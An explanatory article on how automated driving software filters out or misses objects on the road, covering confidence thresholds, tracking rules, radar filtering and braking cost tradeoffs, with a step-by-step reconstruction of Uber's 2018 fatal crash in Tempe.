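# Why autonomous vehicles ignore objects on the road without a recorded reason, and how such failures are found

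## How a driving system decides what to react to, and where an object can drop out

A vehicle with automated driving features measures its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types, and separate software, called the planner, chooses a path and speed based on that list. A person in the lane affects the car only through these calculations. She can be lost at almost every step, sometimes because a sensor or a learned model misses her, and sometimes because an engineer wrote a rule that removes detections like hers.

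The danger of a missed object depends partly on whether a human is also watching the road. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, explains that up to Level 2 the person in the driver's seat is driving, even when the car is working the pedals, and from Level 3 upwards the system is driving. The US road safety regulator makes the same division in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) aims to perform the whole driving task within set conditions, as a robotaxi does. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human has to stay engaged throughout.

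SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts crash avoidance as part of an automated driving system's job. With driver assistance, the human is nominally responsible for catching whatever the software misses. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) strains that arrangement. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as able to do all of the driving to a chosen destination, while the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over instantly.

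### One person with a bicycle, step by step

The older way to build driving software, and the easier one to follow, is modular. Separate programs handle sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its output to the next. Two modular systems have unusually detailed public documentation. One is Autoware, an open-source project whose *Perception component reference implementation design* describes what its version 2.0.0 does. The other is Uber's 2018 test system, which was running in a car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examines that system rule by rule. Waymo and Tesla run different systems today, but these two are documented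 in enough detail to trace a single object through them.

Suppose a person is pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, as a car approaches at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. The lidar on Uber's car had a range of more than 100 metres, or about five seconds of travel at that speed. Its radar reached 180 metres in a narrow 20-degree field of view and 65 metres in a wider one. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar usually supplies geometry, cameras supply meaning (the colour of a traffic light, the words on a sign), and radar supplies speed and copes with rain, fog and dust. The sensors produce points, images and echoes, which have not yet been sorted into objects. Anything out of range or hidden behind something else is already missing from this data.

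Autoware's default setup detects objects by two routes. In one, a neural network called CenterPoint takes the lidar points in a square extending 76.8 metres in each direction, divides the square into cells 32 centimetres wide, and outputs boxes, each with an object type and a confidence score. The software drops any box that scores below 0.35. If the person with the bicycle scores 0.34, this route passes on nothing about her. An optional validator can also remove boxes that contain no obstacle points.

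The other route detects objects without recognising them, by grouping neighbouring lidar points into clusters. This helps with shapes the network handles badly. Before clustering, the software deletes points that belong to the ground or match a stored map. Afterwards, it keeps only the clusters that lie on mapped lanes. This route may therefore miss someone waiting on the central reservation until she steps into a lane.

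Every such cutoff trades false alarms against missed objects. A false alarm is a report of, or reaction to, a hazard that is not there. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. A missed object is a real one that the perception system never reports. Lowering the threshold lets more false alarms through, and raising it loses more real objects. Engineers have reasons, explained later, for not simply setting it low. The settings can also differ from what the designers intended. Autoware's designers intended a high threshold for camera-only detection to limit false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one, and its camera detector keeps anything that scores 0.2 or more.

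Tracking links detections over time. Autoware's tracker predicts where each known object will be at the time of the new data, looks for a matching detection, starts new tracks for unmatched detections, and removes tracks that are old or overlap. This gives each object an identity and a speed. The tracker can also keep track of an object when one detector briefly loses it, but only if the object already has a track. A single detection gives little information about which way a person is walking.

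Uber's system also assigned each object a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". A person walking a bicycle does not fit neatly into any of these. The class mattered because the software next predicted the object's path from its tracking history (its stored past positions) and a typical goal for its class. The software generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

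The system also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the speeds it had observed, but only while it kept detecting the person and classifying her as a pedestrian. If the classification changed, the prediction step no longer used her earlier positions. The system could therefore treat a person walking steadily across the road as a bicycle that had just appeared and would presumably ride along its lane. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

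Autoware passes its planner a list of objects that were not in the map, each with a class, a shape and predicted paths. As of 2025, one planning module used only this list and not the lidar points themselves, so if recognition lost an object, the car could not deal with it. The module's documentation, *Obstacle Cruise Planner*, included this among its known limits.

That module then ignores obstacles that are not in front of the car and selects from the rest by type, speed and sideways distance from the planned path. It plans a stop only for the nearest obstacle that qualifies. If stopping would require braking harder than a set limit, it cancels the planned stop, because its designers did not intend the module for emergency braking. Unless another part of the system takes over, the car can therefore respond less to a person whom the perception system recognises late than to one it recognises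 early.

Uber's system had a comparable limit on braking. It would not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 45 mph needed about 29 metres to stop even if it braked at that limit immediately. If a situation required harder braking, or a faster increase in braking than the design allowed, the software waited one second before braking as a precaution against false alarms. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

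### When the steps are not separate

All of this assumes a system with separate steps that an engineer can inspect one at a time. An end-to-end model is instead a single learned network that turns sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that training uses errors in the final driving to adjust the whole network together, and that the network usually imitates human drivers first, then practises on rare and dangerous cases. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

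Engineers train networks on the driving itself partly because of a weakness in modular systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. A network trained on the driving itself has no such mismatch built in, but it also has no threshold of 0.35 or lane filter that someone could look up afterwards. If the person with the bicycle doesn't change the network's output, the cause is somewhere in its learned numbers. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, acknowledged this drawback in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, saying that Tesla used to prefer the modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug".

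Some end-to-end methods skip perception and prediction altogether, while others, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), learn object detection as a side task so that people can interpret the network more easily. The resulting object list shows what the network can detect, but the chosen path may have depended on something else.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still outputs a readable list of objects along the way, and a separate layer in the car that checks each proposed path. Engineers who know what was in a scene can compare it with the list to see what is missing. Waymo says these objects also make the safety check possible, which suggests that the check may miss a person who is missing from the list.

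### Three ways to ignore an object

The perception system may never report the object. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call this failure silent because the planner receives no sign that anything is missing. They ran CenterPoint, the type of detector that Autoware uses by default, on recorded city drives and checked only the road up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. In 918 of 6,019 test frames, about 15%, at least one labelled road user had no matching detection within 3 metres. A badly placed box counts as a miss here, and a tracker may bridge a gap of one frame, so 15% is not the rate of dangerous events. However, the researchers kept every detection that scored above 0.1, and a stricter cutoff could only have added to the misses.

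A rule may discard an object after the sensors and some of the software have registered it, so the planner does not react to it. Autoware's lane filter can remove a cluster of points this way, and Uber's software did the same to objects beside the car's path that it could not identify and labeled "other". Discarded objects are hard to separate cleanly from missed ones. When a detector proposes a box that falls just short of the confidence threshold, the detector has discarded the object, but the planner receives nothing, just as if the object had been missed.

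The planner may also keep the object but give it too little weight. For example, the system may predict that the person with the bicycle will move along the next lane, or it may slow the car a little when it should stop. In a modular system, an engineer can usually tell these three cases apart by finding the last stage at which the object was present. A pure end-to-end model may have no such stages to check, in which case an engineer can say little more than that the object was given too little weight.

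### Three ways the reason can be missing

Yatbaz and colleagues note that a missed object may not leave even a weak candidate detection. The log then contains a normal-looking list of objects, with no sign that one is missing. If the car saved its raw sensor data, the object may still appear there, but someone has to suspect a miss and look for it.

In other cases the log contains the result but not the rule or computation that produced it. An entry might list an object's class as "other" and its predicted path as static. To understand why the car kept going, a reader would also need to know that the software gave "other" objects no goal. NTSB investigators could work this out because Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data and they learned how the design worked. The reason is harder to recover from an end-to-end model, because even a complete copy of the network's internal numbers would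 not give an explanation that a person could read.

The reason may also be in a company file that outsiders cannot see. Under its crash-reporting order, NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written crash narrative, where a reader would most naturally look for an explanation.

### Why no fault code appears

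A fault code records that a diagnostic check failed, for example because a sensor stopped responding. According to the NTSB, a sensor error or even a data-recording problem could make Uber's system disengage immediately and sound an alert. The system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash. It did not define repeated changes in a person's classification as a fault.

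The car industry has separate standards for the two situations. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that behave dangerously without malfunctioning, because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly, a rule for combining sensor data is fragile, or the decision algorithm does something unexpected. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as an unusual road sign that nobody included; Uber's lack of a goal for people crossing mid-block seems to be one. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either can have no effect until a particular situation on the road,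 called a triggering condition, exposes it.

ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults but treats them separately because the remedies differ. The distinction also matters for diagnostic software, which checks whether a component meets its specification. A detector with a threshold of 0.35 meets its specification when it discards a detection of a person scored at 0.34, so the software cannot flag the error without separate information that a person was there.

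## Why driving software is designed to disregard some detections

The threshold that discards a person scored at 0.34 exists because sensors also produce many detections of things that are not there or do not matter. A car that braked for all of them would be useless as transport and dangerous in traffic, so engineers have to decide how much evidence the car needs before it reacts.

### The cost rule

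Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, treat a collision alarm as a decision that can go wrong in two ways. Let p be the probability that the car will hit something if it carries on. If it carries on and hits something, the cost is C_miss. If it brakes and there was nothing to hit, the cost is C_false. The two correct decisions cost nothing. Carrying on then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, so the car should brake when

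p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false. Braking becomes the cheaper choice once p passes

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The probability of collision at which the car should brake depends only on how much worse an unnoticed collision is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the car should brake when a collision is more likely than not. In an example from Motro and colleagues, an unnoticed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and if it is a thousand times as bad, about 0.1%.

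Even though a collision can kill someone, a car should not brake at the slightest suspicion, because few suspicions are correct. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. Suppose it reacts wrongly in one decision out of 10,000, or 3,600 times in 1,000 hours, and a genuine emergency comes up once in that time. The probability that a given reaction is to a real hazard is then about 0.03%. Even if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is about 0.1%, so the car should carry on. If a filter removes 99% of the false reactions and keeps the real one, the probability rises to 1 in 37, nearly 3%, and the car should brake. Driving software uses filters for this reason, but a filter may also remove the real hazard.

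The rule assumes that braking prevents the collision, but late braking may only make it less severe. If braking would remove just a fifth of the harm, the threshold in the ten-to-one case rises from 9% to 33%, so the car needs stronger evidence to brake for a hazard it detects late. The rule also needs a good estimate of p. Motro and colleagues show that an error of size ε in the estimate can add up to ε × (C_miss + C_false) to the expected cost, so the same error can do more harm when C_miss is large. A detector's confidence score rates how likely a box is to contain an object, often on a scale specific to that detector. It doesn't measure how likely the car is to hit the object, so it can't simply be used as p.

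### Braking for nothing can injure people

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) closed an investigation into sudden, unnecessary braking by cars from Zoox, a robotaxi company. The regulator concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, each involving a road user such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three of which caused injuries. Zoox described two of them in a chronology filed with NHTSA. In Las Vegas in April 2024, a test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes quickly approached another Zoox car from behind. The car's software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. Zoox thought neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare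 and the harm was slight, but it filed a recall in March 2025 for software it had already replaced. Tesla drivers have also complained of unexpected braking.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the car brakes. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), engineers tune emergency braking for extremely few false alarms, and accept more misses, because the system brakes abruptly in the last seconds and a car behind may not stop in time. The same work proposes a gentler system that limits how suddenly braking builds up. A false alarm then does less harm, so the system can react to weaker evidence. If gentler braking cut C_false to a tenth, the 9% threshold would fall to 1%. But gentle braking needs more road, so it helps only with objects that the car detects early.

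US law will require cars to disregard at least one kind of real object. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires new cars to stop for other vehicles and for pedestrian dummies. It also includes a false-activation test with a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, 2.4 metres by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. The plate is large, metallic and directly in the lane, but the car must drive over it without adding 0.25 g or more of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to what the driver applies.

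### Filters on single detections

Most detectors first discard detections that score below a confidence threshold. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests such a threshold in a camera check that confirms or rejects possible obstacles detected by radar. At a threshold of 0.025, the check confirmed 99.4% of real obstacles, but a third of its confirmations were false. Thresholds between 0.05 and 0.08 best balanced missed obstacles against false confirmations. Above 0.1, the share of real obstacles confirmed fell too quickly to be acceptable for emergency braking.

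At the same setting of 0.025, about 77% of confirmations were correct in controlled daytime sessions, compared with 27% in the evening, when street lamps and shiny surfaces produced extra edges in the image. The check still confirmed every real obstacle in the evening sessions.

Detectors also report the same object several times, because a typical detector scores many overlapping regions, as Motro and Ghosh (2019) explain in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the best box left. It assumes that boxes around different objects won't overlap much, since two solid objects cannot occupy the same space. That holds for boxes on an overhead plan of the road, but in a camera image the boxes around two people can overlap heavily when one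 stands partly in front of the other.

Engineers commonly measure overlap as the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by 30% of its width, share 0.7 of a box out of 1.3, an overlap of 54%. If the limit is 50%, the software deletes one of the boxes, even if they mark two different people. This hardly matters while the two walk together, since the car would stop for either of them, but it matters if the person whose box was deleted steps into the road alone.

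### Waiting for repeated detections

A single detection may be a glitch. If stray detections appeared at random in a tenth of frames, three in a row at the same spot would happen about once in a thousand tries. So trackers wait for repeated detections before they confirm a new object. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes a common rule that confirms a track after M detections in the last N frames. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) requires detections in a set number of consecutive frames. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) outputs only tracks that have at least five detections and are at least half a second old.

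Some trackers drop new tracks more readily than established ones. *aUToTrack* (2019) deletes a new track after one frame without a matching detection during its trial period, but deletes an established track only after five such frames in a row.

The delay is easy to calculate. Suppose the tracker needs three consecutive detections and any miss sends the count back to zero. Let d be the chance of detecting the object in each frame. To reach a run of three, the tracker must first reach a run of two and then get one more detection, which it does with probability d; otherwise it starts again. The average wait for three is therefore the average wait for two, plus one frame, all divided by d. Working up from a single detection, which takes 1/d frames on average, gives

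1/d + 1/d² + 1/d³ = (d⁻³ − 1) / (1 − d).

With d at 0.7, confirmation takes 6.4 frames on average. At ten frames a second and 20 metres a second, the car travels about 13 metres in that time. With d at 0.95, confirmation takes 3.3 frames on average, or about 7 metres. A perfect detector would need 3 frames, or 6 metres. At 0.7, about one object in seven is still unconfirmed after ten frames, when the car has covered 20 metres, compared with fewer than one in a thousand at 0.95. The rule adds very little delay for an object that is easy to see, but much more for someone in dark clothes at the edge of the detector's range.

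### When the same error repeats

A detector's results in successive frames are usually related, although all of this treats them as independent. Motro and Ghosh point out that a detector that fails on an object will probably fail again a tenth of a second later, because the object and its surroundings have hardly changed. They give the example of a car that a lidar detector lost for three frames, probably because it was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light. If a tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists and assumes independent misses with a 5% chance each, three misses cut its estimate to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the estimate is still 87.5%.

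The worked example has a very different result if the detector's misses are correlated across frames. A detector that detects 70% of objects in every frame and the other 30% in none still has an average detection rate of 0.7 per frame. But the tracker confirms the first group after three frames and never confirms the rest, however long the car takes to reach them.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and varied the car's detection errors. The number of collisions depended much more on the length of the gaps in detection than on the share of frames with a detection. Repeated position errors can also be dangerous. *The missing link* (2021) describes how they could cause a car to calculate the wrong speed for oncoming traffic and turn left when it should wait. It names rain or snow as a possible shared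 cause of these errors.

A safety argument that assumes missed detections are independent can badly underestimate the risk of a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a 5% rate, the probability of fourteen in a row would be about 6 in 10 billion billion. Yet Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found that a detector missed a real car in the vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds, or about 160 labelled frames.

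Requiring consecutive detections does not help much against persistent false alarms, either. Kaul and colleagues also found that one system tracked a phantom object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Radar has the same problem with clutter, detections that match no real object at their position. According to *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021), groups of these detections can recur over consecutive measurements and look like road users to a neural network.

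### Why radar software drops things that stand still

Radar uses the change in frequency of the echo to measure how quickly each reflecting point is approaching. Stationary objects, such as lamp posts, also approach relative to a moving car. *RadarTrack* (2025) explains how to distinguish them from moving objects. A stationary point approaches at the car's speed multiplied by the cosine of the point's angle from the direction of travel. If the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, a stationary point straight ahead approaches at 20 metres a second, and one 60 degrees to the side approaches at 10. Points that fit this pattern are stationary, and the rest are moving.

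The software can then delete the stationary points. *A Multi-Stage Clustering Framework for Automotive Radar Data* (2019) does this before grouping points into objects, because its method is meant to detect only moving road users. *SAFERad* (2025) describes the same step, along with cropping the data to a set area around the car and removing weak reflections.

Engineers design driving software to disregard some detections because many stationary things reflect radar strongly and are harmless. Suzuki warns in a manual for its Baleno that the radar may mistake footbridges, overpasses and road signs for a vehicle ahead. Radars that measure height poorly have trouble telling a bridge above the road from a truck parked on the road. Suzuki also warns in the manual that the radar may not detect stopped vehicles.

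Some cruise control systems react to an object only if the radar has detected it moving. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, an owner's guide page, describes a case where the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle. The adaptive cruise control will not react, because it never detected the stopped vehicle moving. Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor* says the company's adaptive cruise control doesn't brake for stationary vehicles, or for people and animals at all. Both are driver assistance functions, and the manufacturers expect the driver to brake.

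Someone crossing the road can also look stationary to radar. If a person 5 degrees off the car's heading walks at 1.5 metres a second at right angles to its path, their movement changes the closing speed by only about 0.13 metres a second. *SAFERad* gives the speed resolution of most automotive radars as about 0.25 metres a second, so the radar could not tell that person from a post by speed alone. A robotaxi also has lidar and cameras, which do not depend on closing speed, so deleting these radar points is most dangerous when the other sensors detect the person poorly.

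### Places, objects and reactions that software rules out

Autoware's lane filter drops clusters of points that lie off the mapped road. Other systems crop the scene to the strip the car is about to drive through, so that kerbs and parked cars don't trigger the brakes. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, measured what happens when the strip has the wrong shape. They were designing a backup braking system with its own lidar. In their simulations, the car approached a cylinder 60 centimetres high at the outer edge of its path, on straight roads and on bends, at up to 30 km/h.

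A strip based only on the path of the car's rear corners missed the cylinder in 57.74% of runs, mostly on tight bends, where the front of the car swings wider than the rear. A simple four-sided region detected it every time, but so late that the car still hit it in 36.1% of runs. A strip calculated from all four corners prevented every collision, although all of these regions would look sensible on a straight road.

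Software can also treat an object as harmless to hit. In the cost rule, p then becomes the probability that the object would do damage. Suppose an object is certainly in the lane, and the software estimates a 98% chance that it is an empty bag and a 2% chance that it is solid. The car should drive through if hitting a solid object is ten times as bad as braking unnecessarily, but brake if it is a hundred times as bad. Waymo has used a "damage score" for objects. Pan and colleagues use a simpler test, in which their monitor ignores anything below a minimum size and sets a higher minimum for objects that seem to float above the ground. Such rules depend on the software identifying the object correctly, and it is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar objects.

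Finally, a system can accept a detection but delay its response, as Uber's test car did with the one-second pause that the NTSB examined. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 20 metres in that time.

### How reasonable filters add up

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second can detect an obstacle from 60 metres away, with a 0.7 chance of doing so in each frame. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 28.6 metres to stop. If the tracker requires three detections in a row, the car travels another 12.8 metres on average before it brakes, and stops after about 41 metres. If the car instead responds to the first detection but always waits one second before braking hard, it stops after about 51 metres. With both rules, it needs about 61 metres and hits the obstacle. Testing each rule separately would not reveal this collision, because the car stops in time under either rule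 alone.

Losses build up in the same way. Six filters that each keep 95% of real hazards would together keep only 74% if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because an object that is small, low, dark and still is difficult for several filters at once. The total loss would then be smaller than 26%, but concentrated on the same few kinds of object, such as a person lying on the ground. Zoox recalled its software in May 2025 because a stopped or very slow car could, in rare cases, drive on without continuing to detect someone lying right beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

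Pan and colleagues measured the combined effect of several rules in the decision stage of their monitor. They simulated 200,000 encounters in which a pedestrian-sized target crossed in front of the car. Of these, 34,663 would have ended in a collision that prompt braking could have avoided, and the monitor failed to brake in 24.2% of those cases. It braked needlessly in only 1.12% of the encounters that would have ended without a collision.

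Much of the loss came from the switch between two braking rules. The first brakes for any object in the car's path, but it turns off after three scans, once the tracker has a stable track. The second brakes only after several consecutive scans in which the danger is urgent, and a target 40 centimetres wide becomes urgent only when it is very close. When the monitor did brake, it braked on average 0.35 seconds before the impact would have happened. With a vehicle braking ahead, it missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions.

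The researchers accept the misses because the monitor is a last resort, and they expect the main driving system to handle a person who stays visible for several scans. This is reasonable as long as the main system has not filtered out the same person.

### Would better sensors or larger models make filters unnecessary?

Disregarding some detections is partly a workaround for poor sensors and weak software. A car with a good lidar has less need to guess whether a stationary radar echo is a bridge or a truck. NVIDIA's *Perceiving with Confidence* reports that neural networks trained on radar data make it feasible to detect stationary vehicles, including those under overpasses. NVIDIA sells this technology, but the reasoning is plausible because a network that can use an object's shape need not rely on its movement.

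A car with two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose two independent sensors each miss 10% of hazards and each report a phantom in 1% of empty scenes. If the car brakes when either one reports something, it misses 1% of hazards and brakes in about 2% of empty scenes. If both must agree, it brakes in only 0.01% of empty scenes but misses 19% of hazards. *The Safety Shell* (2023) shows unnecessary braking in tests where a backup channel detected a ghost object. Two designs that always acted on the backup's intervention braked severely, while a car without the backup was unaffected.

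In a more recent comparison on real recordings from the nuScenes dataset, Kaul and colleagues found that two lidar-only systems produced 36,239 and 40,172 false car tracks, while a system that combined lidar with cameras produced 3,440. But the combined system also missed slightly more real cars, with 3,865 missed tracks against 3,252 and 3,554. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, it again produced far fewer false tracks than the lidar-only systems, and its number of misses was between theirs.

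This doesn't show that adding cameras causes misses, because the researchers used a score threshold of 0.1 for every system. The detectors' scores have different scales, so 0.1 may have been a stricter cutoff for the combined system. Lowering it would probably recover some of the missed cars but add false tracks. Better sensing improves the tradeoff between missed cars and false tracks, but engineers still have to choose a threshold.

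In November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing the new automatic emergency braking standard by two years, to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected".

End-to-end models may have no separate filters, but they still have to turn uncertain evidence into a single path, so they will also sometimes drive on when there is a small chance of a hazard. How high that chance must be before the car responds depends on the driving examples the model was trained on and on how heavily the training penalised a needless stop compared with a collision.

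## Crashes reconstructed from full vehicle logs: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Design documents can show that several sensible rules might combine to cause a collision, but to tell which rules mattered in a particular crash, investigators need the car's logs and an explanation of what the entries mean. They had both for two crashes in which an automated driving system hit a pedestrian. One involved Uber, in Tempe in March 2018, and the other involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), in San Francisco in October 2023. In both cases the sensors detected the pedestrian several seconds before the car hit her.

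### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. A 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across the street from the median, on the car's left. The street was lit but had no crosswalk there. The NTSB built this timeline from data Uber's driving system recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
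|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
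| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The radar first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time the system changed her label, it discarded her tracking history. With no earlier positions to use at 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before the crash, it predicted that she would stay where she was. Based on the lane widths, she walked roughly 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds between detection and the crash, or about 1.6 metres a second.

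Keeping the history might not have saved her. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept one label long enough to have some history, but it still predicted the wrong path. It treated her as a vehicle or bicycle that would follow its lane, so it predicted that she would travel along the lane to the left of the car, when she was walking across the road.

Labeling the victim correctly as a pedestrian would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign a goal of crossing the street to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

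At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane and the label had switched back to "other", so the software treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, so the plan steered the car into her path. Three-tenths of a second later the plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

It then began what Uber called action suppression, the one-second pause before hard braking. The pause was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

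The driving system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have done

The figures below are rough estimates of the pause's effect, based on the recorded speeds and the NTSB's timeline. The agency did not publish these estimates.

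At the start of action suppression the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and it covered about 22.3 metres before the impact. If a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v follows from its starting speed v₀:

v² = v₀² − 2ad.

If the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the first instant, its impact speed v would have been given by v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3, or about 60. It would have hit the pedestrian at 7.8 metres per second, about 17 mph, with a fifth of the kinetic energy it had in the actual collision.

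But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. From zero, the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach full allowed braking, which is longer than the time left. It was already slowing at about 1.2 metres per second squared for a planned turn, so it would have needed slightly less time.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
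| What happened | 39 mph |
| Both limits, building up from zero | 35 mph |
| Both limits, building up from the gentle slowing already under way | 30 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once, with no limit on build-up | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds | 13 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 9 metres per second squared on that road. No real brake reaches that rate instantly, so the last row is an ideal case. The limit on how quickly braking could build up made a bigger difference than the limit of 7 metres per second squared on braking itself.

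Removing the pause alone would probably have changed little. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The pause and the rule against braking only to soften an impact were both needed to produce a 39 mph collision with almost no braking.

Neither rule would have applied if the software had predicted her path earlier. A car at 44 mph that keeps to both limits needs about 42 metres to stop, so Uber's car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact to stop in time. By then, the system had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

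### The Volvo brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system, City Safety, could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems could not run together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands.

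Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, in part because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. Slowing from about 44 mph to below 10 would also exceed the 28 mph reduction that the NTSB gives as the system's maximum for pedestrians. Still, the braking estimates above suggest that a car braking hard at 1.4 seconds would have come close to stopping, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. The NTSB found that switching off City Safety without fully replacing it had removed a layer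 of protection.

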